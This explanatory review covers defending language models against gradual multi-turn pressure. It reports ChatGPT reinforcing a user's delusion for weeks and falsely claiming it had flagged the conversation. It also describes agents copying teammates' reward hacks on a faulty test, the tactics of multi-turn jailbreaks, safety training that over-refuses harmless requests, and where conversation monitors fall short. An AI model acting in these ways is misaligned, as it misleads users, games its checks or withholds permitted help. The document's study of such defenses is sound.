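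Developers can train models directly to resist false claims. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five leading models illogical medical requests that misrepresented how equivalent drugs are related. The models had the knowledge to spot the error, yet some complied with every request. Fine-tuning on examples of illogical requests, along with prompts that allowed rejection and emphasized recalling the facts, brought rejection rates close to perfect. They also tested whether the training carried over to other kinds of request. Such training teaches a model to check a premise against what it knows, which is closer to the skill needed here than recognizing a forbidden topic. But a model could also learn from these examples to distrust users in general.

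Preference training could guard against that by including conversations in which the user is right. When the user is wrong, the preferred reply keeps the answer, and when he is right, the preferred reply changes it. Suppose the two kinds are equally common and a model learns only a general tendency to agree. It then has a margin of *m* on half of the pairs and −*m* on the other half, so its average loss is

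½ log(1 + exp(−*m*)) + ½ log(1 + exp(*m*))

This loss is about 0.69 at *m* = 0, where training starts, and about 0.81 at *m* = 1. It rises in the same way for a general tendency to resist. Neither habit can lower the loss, so the model has to use what the user said. This holds only if the two kinds of conversation don't differ in some superficial way, such as the user's politeness, that the model could learn instead.

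### The case of Allan Brooks

The tests above last at most 25 turns and concern claims that matter little to the user. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto, had a much longer exchange with ChatGPT. It began with thought experiments, and he came to believe he had discovered a mathematical formula that would change the world.

*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Steven Adler, 2025) analyzes the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world depended on him and that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet. It urged him to report them to the US National Security Agency, and it treated supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die.

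Brooks met no resistance from ChatGPT, and its replies dispelled the doubts he often expressed. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues report in a review for a psychiatry podcast that he repeatedly asked for confirmation and that ChatGPT replied more than fifty times that the discovery was real. At one point he asked whether it was just hyping him up. Each question gave the model an opportunity to correct itself, but none contained a harmful request that could have triggered a refusal.

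The false reassurance continued after Brooks realized what had happened. When he wanted to report the conversation to OpenAI, ChatGPT told him it was escalating it for internal review. He asked whether that was true, and it said it had manually triggered a flag. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't do this and can't see whether any automatic flag exists. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who answered his first detailed report with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him.

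Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in these transcripts. The company could therefore have detected the problem from the model's replies, even though the user asked for nothing prohibited. This doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI saw a warning during the conversation. A later section discusses monitors that read whole conversations.

This one case is enough to show that a widely used product could reinforce a delusion for weeks. The transcripts record what the model wrote, so the evidence doesn't depend on Brooks's memory. Brooks had no psychiatric history, which makes it harder to attribute the episode to an existing illness.

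The case drew attention because it was extreme, so it can't show how common such episodes are. It also can't show that ChatGPT caused the belief. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) points out that delusions are not rare in the general population, and that researchers can't yet separate those that chatbots cause from those they worsen or merely accompany. One case also can't isolate the effect of the conversation's length. The fifty reassurances stayed in the history and may have made the next one more likely, as Johnson and Huo's data on harmed users suggest, but there is no comparison conversation in which ChatGPT disagreed early.

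### What OpenAI has measured and changed

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, a model might correctly point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI based this on experience with its product and published no figures on long conversations. It did report that GPT-5 gave over 25 percent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies.

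A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced plans to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. The puzzle results support this approach when a model can check the claims involved, but they give less reason to expect that reasoning will stop a model from endorsing a user's choices.

In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported more detailed measurements. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, automatic graders found that a new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the August version, an 89 percent reduction in undesired replies. Clinicians who compared the new version with GPT-4o found a 39 percent reduction. The two reductions don't conflict, because they use different baselines and possibly different conversations,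 but the improvement looks more modest in the clinicians' comparison. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

OpenAI also built a set of long conversations that were likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95 percent reliable in them. The published comparison covers users who ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide, so the figure doesn't show how reliable the models would be in a case like Brooks's, where the user made no harmful request.

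The same publication estimated that 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure and that detecting them means accepting some false positives.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described training aimed at risk that emerges gradually. ChatGPT learned to interpret an ordinary-looking request in light of earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. It also began receiving short safety notes from earlier conversations. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others. Without the starting rates, these percentages don't show how many unsafe replies remain.

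More informative tests appeared in August. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on new versions of the model, simulated users held extended conversations that changed with the model's replies. The graders assessed every reply, not only the last. These are the shares that followed OpenAI's policies:

| Subject | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version |
|---|---|---|---|
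| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

On self-harm, the share of replies that broke the rules rose from 3.3 percent in June to 9.9 percent in August. OpenAI calls this increase statistically significant but saw no rise in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users. The test uses difficult cases, so its rates don't describe ordinary use. Still, the increase shows that a new model can lose some of the resistance its predecessor had gained.

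For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI reports significant gains on conversations in which the user's intent is clear only from the full exchange. Those tests cover self-harm and violence. They resemble concealed escalation, but they don't measure whether the model will keep telling someone that his discovery is real.

### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Pressure on a model can also come from other models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

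Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. Under the instructions, agents could not write code to suit particular tests, and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated.

Agents working in teams could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with each submission labeled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

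This comparison probably overstates the effect, because the teams produced their records as they worked, and a problem that made one agent likely to cheat would do the same to its teammates. In another experiment, Vaid planted the records so that only the number of cheats differed. One accepted cheat raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

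Luna's high starting rate probably comes from agents being told in a single sentence that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence and no example, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. The agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission. When the record included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent.

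Permission can't fully explain the cheating, since many agents copied cheats that were marked as rejected in the record. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 percent of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Seeing a cheat also gives an agent working code for a test that no honest program can pass.

This resembles gradual persuasion in some ways. The model's parameters and instructions stay the same, and text from someone else leads it to do what it rarely does alone. The effect also depends on what came earlier in the conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 percent of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the second problem's record was empty. The rate was 32 percent among agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the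 rate was 39 percent, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation.

But nobody asked these agents to cheat, and the user's instructions forbade it, so they weren't being sycophantic towards the user. They cheated about as often when the cheating teammate endorsed its approach in a team chat (53 of 84 agents) as when it sent no such message (54 of 84). One exposure to the teammate's example was enough, without a series of small steps. This is closer to the social proof that Meincke and colleagues tested than to a user who keeps arguing.

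Objections from honest teammates reduced cheating, as long as they came early. A chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating to 18 of 84. With this warning, 82 percent of agents cheated if the record had already labeled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 percent if the cheat had no label. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, the share who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds, but only to 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings.

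## Training models on gradual pressure

Developers can prepare a model for gradual pressure with safety tuning aimed at long conversations. Researchers have trained models on stored dialogues with safe replies, had them practice against a simulated user who adapts, and changed single-request training so that more of its effect carries over to conversations.

A lower attack success rate isn't enough to show that the training worked, because a model that refused everything would resist every attack. It also matters how often the model refuses harmless requests, how much ability it has lost, and how well it resists attacks that weren't in its training data.

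### Stored dialogues with safe replies

*MUSE* gets its training data by attacking a model and recording where the attacks work. The harmful questions come from BeaverTails, and the target is Llama-3-8B. An uncensored model plays the user. At each turn, a program picks one of three moves for it: bring up related subjects, ask about one part of the goal, or place the question in a professional setting. After every reply, the program separately asks the target the original harmful question, with the conversation so far as context. GPT-4o rates the safety of the answer from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 counts as a successful attack.

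The program runs many conversations about each question, arranged as a tree in which branches share their early turns. It can therefore estimate how often conversations that pass through each point in the tree end in success.

The first preference pairs come from conversations in which the attack succeeded. The prompt is the full history followed by the harmful question, the rejected reply is the model's unsafe answer, and the preferred reply is a safer rewrite by a model. Other pairs come from intermediate turns after which attacks succeeded unusually often. In these pairs, the prompt ends with the user's harmless-looking message, and the rejected reply is whatever the model answered. Training then applies direct preference optimization to all the pairs.

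The intermediate pairs address a weakness of ordinary preference training, which doesn't penalize a harmless-looking reply for making a harmful one more likely later. But they may also teach too much caution. In the invented example of the forged absence note, the risky turn might be the pupil's request for a template with blanks. The model that rewrites the reply is given the hidden harmful question, which explains the need for caution. The model in training is given only the conversation, which any parent could have written, so it may learn to withhold help from parents who make the same request.

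*MUSE* tested the result on harmful goals from HarmBench, using its own attack and two others that had no part in making the training data. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | Attack | Before training | Standard preference training | MUSE training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MUSE's own | 36.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | ActorAttack | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Chain of Attack | 11.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
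| Qwen2.5-7B | MUSE's own | 78.5% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ActorAttack | 57.0% | 38.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chain of Attack | 39.0% | 20.0% | 16.5% |

On Llama-3-8B, standard preference training worked nearly as well as MUSE, which beat it by at most 3 points. MUSE's advantage was large only against ActorAttack on Qwen. Qwen also remained far more vulnerable than Llama, perhaps because Llama-3-8B generated the assistant's side of every training conversation, so Qwen was trained on conversation histories it might never produce.

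The training reduced measured ability only slightly. Llama-3-8B's scores on school mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, though its score for conversation quality fell from 7.14 to 6.71 out of 10. Qwen lost 2 points in mathematics, as it did under standard preference training. These tests don't include harmless requests that look harmful, so they can't show whether the intermediate pairs caused over-refusal.

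### Strategies that the data leave out

Training on stored dialogues directly changes only how the model replies after those histories. Its effect on other histories depends on whether the model treats them as similar. An attack that reaches the same goal by a different route produces different histories, which is why *TRACE* argues that multi-turn training covers the strategies represented in its dialogues.

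MUSE's results fit a milder version of this claim. Its training protected against two other multi-turn attacks, which also approach a goal through related questions, and against single prompts reworded by the PAIR program, whose success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 9.5 percent to zero. It helped much less against requests disguised as computer code, whose success rate fell from 27.5 to 26.0 percent. Translating requests into other languages still worked 42.5 percent of the time on Llama-3-8B, down from 80.0 percent, and the training made no difference to this attack on Qwen.

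More varied training data would help, but attackers can keep inventing approaches it doesn't cover. *MUSE* suggests learning from live feedback and repeatedly exposing the model to new tactics.

### Practice against a user who adapts

Hu and colleagues applied that idea in SaFeR-Steer, a training method for models that read images as well as text. It starts from single requests about images and has three stages.

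In the first stage, a language model expands each request into a series of user messages. Some series are harmless, some hide a risky goal, and some are strong attacks. The program keeps a strong attack only if it succeeded against a fixed target model.

The second stage produces dialogues for the model in training to imitate. One model rewrites each user message to fit the conversation so far, and a more capable model answers under safety guidelines. A dialogue stays in the data only if its least safe reply scores above a safety threshold and its replies are helpful enough on average. This leaves 12,934 dialogues.

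Hu and colleagues asked three annotators whether a sample of such synthetic dialogues resembled plausible real ones. All three gave the same answer for 91 percent of the sample. This figure also counts dialogues that all three found implausible, so it doesn't show how many seemed realistic.

The third stage is reinforcement learning on 2,000 further dialogues. Another model, the tutor, scores each reply for safety, usefulness and faithfulness, then writes the next attack in response to it. The tutor's scores for a reply combine into a single number between 0 and 1. The reward for the whole conversation is

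reward = λ × worst turn + (1 − λ) × average turn

where λ sets how much the worst turn counts. Suppose λ is 0.5. A conversation with four replies at 0.9 and a last one at 0.1 has an average of 0.74, but its reward is only 0.42. Five replies at 0.7 have a lower average and earn 0.70. Counting the worst turn therefore stops four good answers from making up for one harmful answer. An unhelpful reply also lowers the reward, which discourages the model from simply refusing everything.

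The program samples five conversations from each starting point and compares each conversation's reward with the average of the five. Training then makes replies from above-average conversations more likely and replies from below-average ones less likely. The same comparison applies to every reply in a conversation, so a good early reply can become less likely because of a bad later one.

### What the SaFeR-Steer score means

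The 3-billion-parameter model's multi-turn safety score rose from 12.55 to 55.58, and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 24.66 to 64.89. The score is the percentage of dialogues that pass. An automatic judge rates each reply's safety from −3 to 3, and a dialogue must average at least 2.8 to pass. A bare refusal gets 0 and a correct refusal with a lecture gets 2, so a model could refuse every harmful request and still fail.

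A plainer measure is the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply. For the smaller model, it fell from 82 to 32 percent.

Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered for the smaller model:

| Version | Multi-turn safety score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 12.6 |
| Imitating single-turn examples | 21.8 |
| Imitating single-turn examples, then reinforcement learning | 17.1 |
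| Imitating dialogues | 41.6 |
| Imitating dialogues, then reinforcement learning (full method) | 55.6 |
| Full method without the adaptive attacks | 51.1 |
| Full method without the worst-turn reward | 51.1 |
| Full method without the dialogues to imitate | 24.5 |

Imitating good dialogues contributed about 29 points and reinforcement learning another 14. Removing the adaptive attacks reduced the improvement by only 4.5 points, so most of it doesn't depend on a user who reacts to the model. Without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning achieved little, presumably because the model rarely produced a good conversation to reinforce.

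The test dialogues come from the same kind of pipeline as the training dialogues, which favors the method. SafeMT, an independent set, is a better check on unseen attacks. On SafeMT, the attack success rate against the smaller model fell by about three-quarters in two-turn dialogues, from 25.6 to 6.2 percent, but by less than two-fifths in eight-turn dialogues, from 33.5 to 20.8 percent. The protection was weaker in the longer dialogues even though three-quarters of the reinforcement learning dialogues had seven or more turns.

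The helpfulness score rose from 27 to 70, but this doesn't rule out over-refusal. The judge's instructions count refusing a harmful request as helpful, so a model can raise its score by getting better at refusing harmful requests. The main results include no separate test of harmless requests or general ability. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, which trained similar models on 7,000 dialogues, measures attack success only where refusal is correct and checks for over-refusal separately by comparing how helpful the replies are.

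### Training an explicit decision

*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning with a much simpler reward. At each turn, the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. Because the decision comes before the reply, it influences every word of the reply.

Half of the training conversations are attacks of five kinds, including Crescendo and Foot-In-The-Door, and half are ordinary dialogues. The program has a label for each conversation, so it needs no judge. The model gets 1 point if its decision at the last turn is right and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise.

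A model can exploit even this reward by taking shortcuts. If the program didn't check for a reply, a model could get the full reward by writing "refuse" and stopping. With a limit only on the total length of a conversation, the model padded its easy early replies until no room remained for the difficult last one, so Ma and colleagues limited the length of each reply.

They also trained models with several other methods on the same conversations, which makes the comparison fairer than one across separate papers. X-Boundary, like circuit breakers, changes the model's internal activity. The HarmBench column covers new harmful goals, and the human column covers the human testers' conversations from an earlier section, which were not in the training data. The last column shows how often the model refused harmless requests from XSB, a test of over-refusal.

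| Model and training | Safe, HarmBench | Safe, human attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 62.5% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Imitating safe dialogues | 79.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% |
| MUSE training | 67.5% | 45.3% | 33.2% |
| X-Boundary | 95.0% | 52.0% | 50.3% |
| Explicit decision | 99.5% | 58.5% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 52.5% | 22.3% | 15.6% |
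| Imitating safe dialogues | 65.7% | 35.6% | 40.9% |
| MUSE training | 90.8% | 61.5% | 40.9% |
| X-Boundary | 71.1% | 27.4% | 49.1% |
| Explicit decision | 97.6% | 75.2% | 56.8% |

Every method did much worse against the human attackers than on HarmBench. The explicit decision made Llama almost perfectly safe on HarmBench, but more than 40 percent of its results on the human attacks were unsafe. Both models were at least 96 percent safe on two other unfamiliar test sets, so training can carry over well to some new attacks and poorly to others.

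The rankings also changed with the model. X-Boundary did far better than MUSE training when tested on Llama, but far worse on Qwen. MUSE training had worked very well on an older Llama model in the MUSE paper, so a result on one model is weak evidence about another.

The comparison also fills the gap in MUSE's own tests by measuring over-refusal. After MUSE training, Qwen refused 41 percent of XSB's harmless requests, up from 16 percent, while Llama's rate rose by only 3 percentage points. Because this training used different data from the original, the results show that the method can cause over-refusal, but not how much the original version caused.

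Ma and colleagues' method raised a model's refusal rate on these harmless requests from 16 to 57 percent, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the loss of helpfulness as modest. The rate would be much lower in everyday use, because researchers choose these requests for looking suspicious. But people with legitimate questions about drugs, security or violence do make requests of this kind. General ability hardly changed, with both models' average scores staying within half a point of the originals.

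Even without any training, instructing Qwen to assess and decide before replying raised its average safety across five test sets from 46 to 72 percent. Training then raised it to 93 percent.

### Making single-request training carry over

*TRACE* trains on 400 harmful requests, each with a preferred refusal and a rejected harmful reply. It uses no conversations. Ordinary preference training scores each reply as a whole, whereas *TRACE* selects which tokens in the reply to emphasize most.

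For the refusals, it compares the original model with a public copy whose tendency to refuse other people have removed. If the original finds a token much more likely than the copy does, that token is probably part of what makes the reply a refusal. The difference for token *j* is

*r*ⱼ = log P(original) − log P(copy)

This score alone could give too little weight to the start of the reply. In "I cannot help", the word "cannot" marks the refusal most clearly, but "I" leads to it. TRACE therefore passes part of each later token's credit back to the tokens before it:

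credit of token *j* = *r*ⱼ + 0.5 × credit of token *j* + 1

Suppose the differences for the three words are 1.0, 1.6 and 0.2. The last word keeps a credit of 0.2, "cannot" gets 1.6 + 0.1 = 1.7, and "I" gets 1.0 + 0.85 = 1.85. "I" now has the most credit, although "cannot" had a larger difference. The method then limits how far the tokens' weights can differ and trains the model to produce the refusal, giving the most weight to the tokens with the most credit.

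For the harmful replies, TRACE picks up to ten positions where the model's probability of writing the rejected token has risen most from its starting point. Making only that token less likely could leave a synonym that leads to the same harmful answer, so at each position TRACE trains the model away from a target that combines the rejected token with the model's ten most likely next tokens.

It is less clear that this suppresses the alternatives as intended. A derivation in the paper's appendix shows that, with the setting used, a training step directly lowers the alternatives' scores if all the candidates together have less than half of the model's probability, and raises them if the candidates have more. A language model's ten most likely tokens often have more than half, so at many positions the direct effect may be the opposite of the intended one. Other parts of the training also change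 these scores, and the paper doesn't measure the final effect on harmful alternatives.

Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that the weighting matters most. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate was 27 percent with the full method, 35 percent without suppressing alternatives, and 50 percent without the weighting. Adding only the weighting to standard preference training lowered the rate from 59 to 41 percent.

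### What the fall from 52.81 to 28.98 percent compares

*TRACE* reports that it lowers mean multi-turn attack success from 52.81 to 28.98 percent. The first figure is easy to mistake for the models' rate before training. It is actually the average for W-DOOR, an earlier training method that weights each token only by its own score. The averages over seven attacks, calculated from the paper's results, are:

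| Model | Before training | W-DOOR | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3% | 53.1% | 26.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 59.3% | 27.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4% | 49.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 59.9% | 42.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.1% | 59.0% | 34.4% |
| Average | 57.1% | 52.8% | 29.0% |

Measured from the untrained models, the average attack success rate falls from about 57 to 29 percent, a slightly larger drop than the headline figure. But two rows contain figures that look like copying errors. Before training, all seven attacks have the same success rates on Qwen-3.5-27B as on Llama-3.1-8B, to a hundredth of a point. With W-DOOR, six of the seven rates on Qwen-3.6-27B match those on Llama. On the three smaller models, which don't have this problem, the average falls from 59.5 percent before training to 27.0 percent with TRACE.

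The evidence that TRACE lowers attack success is stronger than the evidence that it beats other methods. The researchers chose TRACE's settings on Llama using the same benchmarks on which they report results, and the settings matter a great deal. Doubling the number of positions and alternatives from 10 to 20 raised attack success from 27 to 47 percent. The version of W-DOOR they tested on the two largest models also lacked its token weights. Still, TRACE worked on four models for which they did not search for the best settings, so tuning on Llama can't explain the whole effect.

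None of the seven attacks appears in the training data. Five of them adapt to the target's replies, and an attack counts as successful if any reply is harmful. X-Teaming remained the most effective, succeeding 54 percent of the time on average and 77 percent of the time on Qwen-3.5-9B. Its conversations in this test usually lasted 70 turns, so the result shows how often an attack can still succeed when it is allowed many queries.

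### The price in harmless refusals

TRACE lowered scores on two multiple-choice tests of general ability by at most 1.23 points, but it increased over-refusal much more. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Llama-3.1-8B refused 5.5 percent before training, 17.2 percent after training with TRACE, and 11.8 percent after training with W-DOOR.

One setting moves the method along this trade-off. It controls a penalty meant to keep training from changing the model's other behavior, and the researchers tried several strengths on Llama:

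| Penalty setting | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.9% | 5.5% | 67.8% |
| 0.01 | 31.3% | 12.2% | 67.6% |
| 0.05 (default) | 27.1% | 17.2% | 66.7% |
| 0.1 | 25.6% | 22.9% | 66.5% |
| 0.2 | 23.6% | 47.5% | 66.2% |

The first setting gives most of the protection and raises refusals of harmless requests by about 7 points. Moving from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers attack success by only 2 points but raises those refusals by 25 points. The knowledge score barely changes, so a developer who checked only general ability would miss the increase in refusals.

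In a published example, a user asks about common criticisms of political leaders and gets a long answer. The user then asks which of these criticisms are most often made of the current president. The trained model refuses, describing criticism of political leaders as illegal or harmful. The judge recorded the attack as unsuccessful, so the mistaken refusal improved the safety score. Errors can also lower the score. The judge marked another attack as successful although its own explanation described a refusal.

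### Training against open pressure

The attacks in these studies mostly hide or disguise the attacker's goal, and the results don't separate hidden escalation from open pressure. The human testers' conversations may include both. Training that makes Crescendo attacks succeed less often may therefore do little when a user offers five new arguments for a request that the model has already recognized as harmful and refused.

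*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) studied persuasion without harmful requests. One model held a sum of money, and another tried to talk it into giving some away. As the holder, Qwen3-8B originally gave away 12.4 percent of the money. After fine-tuning on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant persuades somebody, it gave away 83.5 percent. A company might do similar training to build a sales or fundraising assistant. The dialogues contained nothing hostile, but they also contained almost no examples of declining a request. Ordinary commercial fine-tuning might therefore weaken a model's resistance to open pressure without anyone intending it.

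Fine-tuning on refusals alone had the opposite effect. A model that had given away 90.6 percent gave away nothing after this training, and only 2.1 percent against a more persuasive opponent. So resistance to a stated request seems easy to train, at least in a narrow game. But a holder that never gives anything away has learned to refuse every request, which would be a fault wherever some requests should be granted.

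*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) designed its training data to address this problem. A simulated user argues for three turns, sometimes for a wrong answer and sometimes for the right one, on questions of knowledge and safety. Each turn has two preference pairs, one favoring a better conversational reply and the other favoring the correct position afterward. One data set rewards the model only for resisting misleading arguments, while a second also rewards it for accepting valid corrections, giving it the kind of balance described in the previous section.

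Training for harmful requests could strike a similar balance by pairing conversations in which a user presses for something dangerous with others in which the user clears up a misunderstanding. A nurse whose first question sounded alarming should be able to explain it and get an answer. Ma and colleagues include ordinary conversations in their training, but a chat about an unrelated subject doesn't teach the model when to reverse a refusal.

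### What the leading developers train on

The clearest public evidence comes from OpenAI, which in May 2026 described training ChatGPT to handle risk that emerges gradually. The training targets concealed escalation, at least for self-harm and violence. The published improvements don't show which of the methods above it resembles, or how it affects ChatGPT's responses to a user who argues openly.

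Most of the team behind *ShallowDefend* works at Microsoft Research, so at least one large company is studying such training, though this doesn't show that Microsoft uses it in its products. The experiments cover open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The largest closed models may respond differently, since the ranking of the same methods differed even between two 8-billion-parameter models.

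## Safeguards that read the whole conversation

Besides training the model to change its replies, a developer can run a separate monitor, usually another model, that reads the conversation and intervenes if it detects misuse. The monitor can detect only misuse that is evident from the part of the conversation it reads.

### One turn, one conversation or several

In their review, Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of observation. A turn-level monitor reads only the current message or reply, a session-level monitor reads one full conversation, and a cross-session monitor reads several linked conversations.

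In the invented case of the forged absence note, no turn-level monitor can detect the forgery, because the pupil's last message contains only two names. A session-level monitor also reads the template, the request for a parent's tone and the mention of a bad cold. Together, these make a forgery more likely but don't prove it.

A user can also divide a goal among separate conversations that each look harmless. Li and colleagues argue for linking such conversations, based on an analysis of published methods rather than an experiment.

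*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compares three detectors on 336 test cases. A detector that judged each conversation separately found 44.6 percent of the attacks. One that picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's conversations found 72.0 percent. The third, also called Magnet, found 75.0 percent. It uses an expert-written list of the parts that make up each kind of attack, records which parts a user has obtained, and flags the user once enough of them belong to the same attack.

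Both linked detectors caught about 30 percentage points more of the attacks than the first detector, so linking the conversations seems to matter more than how they are linked. However, the attacks covered only two kinds of harm, and Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have broken down in advance.

### How a monitor reads a conversation

The simplest method is to give a classifier the full text after every turn, but this takes a lot of computation in long conversations. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that turns each message or reply into a compact set of numbers. A small second network reads these summaries together and returns to the detailed text where necessary.

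They tested this on 14,038 conversations and report an F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines recall, the share of attacks that the detector finds, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the other systems tested, scored 0.07 lower and wrongly flagged about twice the share of harmless conversations.

Another approach is to keep a short running record of the conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes one that tracks how far the subject has drifted, what the model has disclosed and whether its refusals are softening. The paper also measures how soon the detector reacts, which matters because a flag raised after the harmful reply comes too late to prevent it.

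*SpecGuard* (2026) compares several detectors on two sets of multi-turn attacks. Two general guard classifiers found 54 to 68 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 12 to 24 percent of harmless dialogues. Two detectors that track the conversation found 90 to 98 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4 to 8 percent of harmless dialogues. SpecGuard's own detector did no worse on the longest group of dialogues than on shorter ones, but that group includes dialogues as short as five turns.

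### THRD

*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs no training. A language model follows written instructions to score the risk of the current message from 1 to 5, decide whether the conversation so far shows harmful intent, and check whether the last reply could help someone do harm. The last check happens after the user has received the reply, so it affects only the next turn.

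A formula then combines the judgments:

risk = *R* + [1 − (*R* − 1) / 4] × *H*

*R* is the score of the current message, and *H* combines the two warnings from earlier turns. *H* counts fully when the message looks harmless (*R* = 1) and not at all when the message is as bad as possible (*R* = 5). If the risk hasn't fallen over three turns, the program adds a penalty. It answers normally up to a risk of 2, answers cautiously up to 3.5 and refuses above that. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in the conversation.

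Suppose a message scores 2. With no earlier warnings, the risk is 2 and the user gets a normal answer. If earlier warnings make *H* equal to 2, the risk is 2 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5 and the user gets a cautious answer. If the penalty for a risk that hasn't fallen also applies, the program refuses the message.

Ma, Xu and colleagues compared THRD with two defenses designed for single messages, which they applied separately at every turn. The table shows how often two multi-turn attacks succeeded on HarmBench goals, and how often each model refused harmless requests from XSTest:

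| Model and defense | X-Teaming | Tempest | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no defense | 100% | 84.3% | 9.6% |
| PROACT | 63.5% | 2.6% | 19.7% |
| SAGE | 86.2% | 4.9% | 61.2% |
| THRD | 4.0% | 2.1% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, no defense | 86.7% | 84.7% | 16.0% |
| PROACT | 47.4% | 2.4% | 16.8% |
| SAGE | 17.5% | 6.7% | 99.6% |
| THRD | 1.6% | 0.6% | 18.8% |

The turn-level defenses stopped most Tempest attacks, so blocking a multi-turn attack doesn't always require a monitor that reads the history. X-Teaming hides its goal better. On Llama, scoring only the current message with THRD cut X-Teaming's success rate from 86.7 to 33.3 percent, and adding the two checks on earlier turns cut it to 1.6 percent.

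THRD refused the opening message in 18 percent of X-Teaming attacks on Qwen and 29 percent on Llama, but it caught nearly all the others by the third turn. These attacks evidently become detectable early, and Ma, Xu and colleagues expect slower ones to be harder to detect. They didn't test attacks designed specifically against THRD.

XSTest consists of single requests, so its over-refusal figures don't capture how THRD's rule of refusing everything after one refusal affects harmless conversations. If each turn of a harmless conversation had an independent 1 percent chance of triggering a refusal, THRD would shut down about 18 percent of harmless 20-turn conversations (1 − 0.99²⁰). Ma, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too strict for general use. THRD also adds about 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single graphics card, mostly to analyze the history.

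### Defensive M2S

*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) tries to reduce the computation needed for monitoring by shortening the conversation. It adapts "multi-turn to single-turn" (M2S), the method of merging a conversation into a single prompt that *One-Shot is Enough* used for attacks. The program deletes the model's replies and lists the user's messages with hyphens, with numbers or as lines of code. A guard model then learns to classify the list as safe or unsafe.

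The savings in training are large because the usual method trains on every stage of a conversation: the first turn, then the first two, and so on. If every message and reply has 100 tokens, a ten-turn conversation requires

200 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 11,000 tokens

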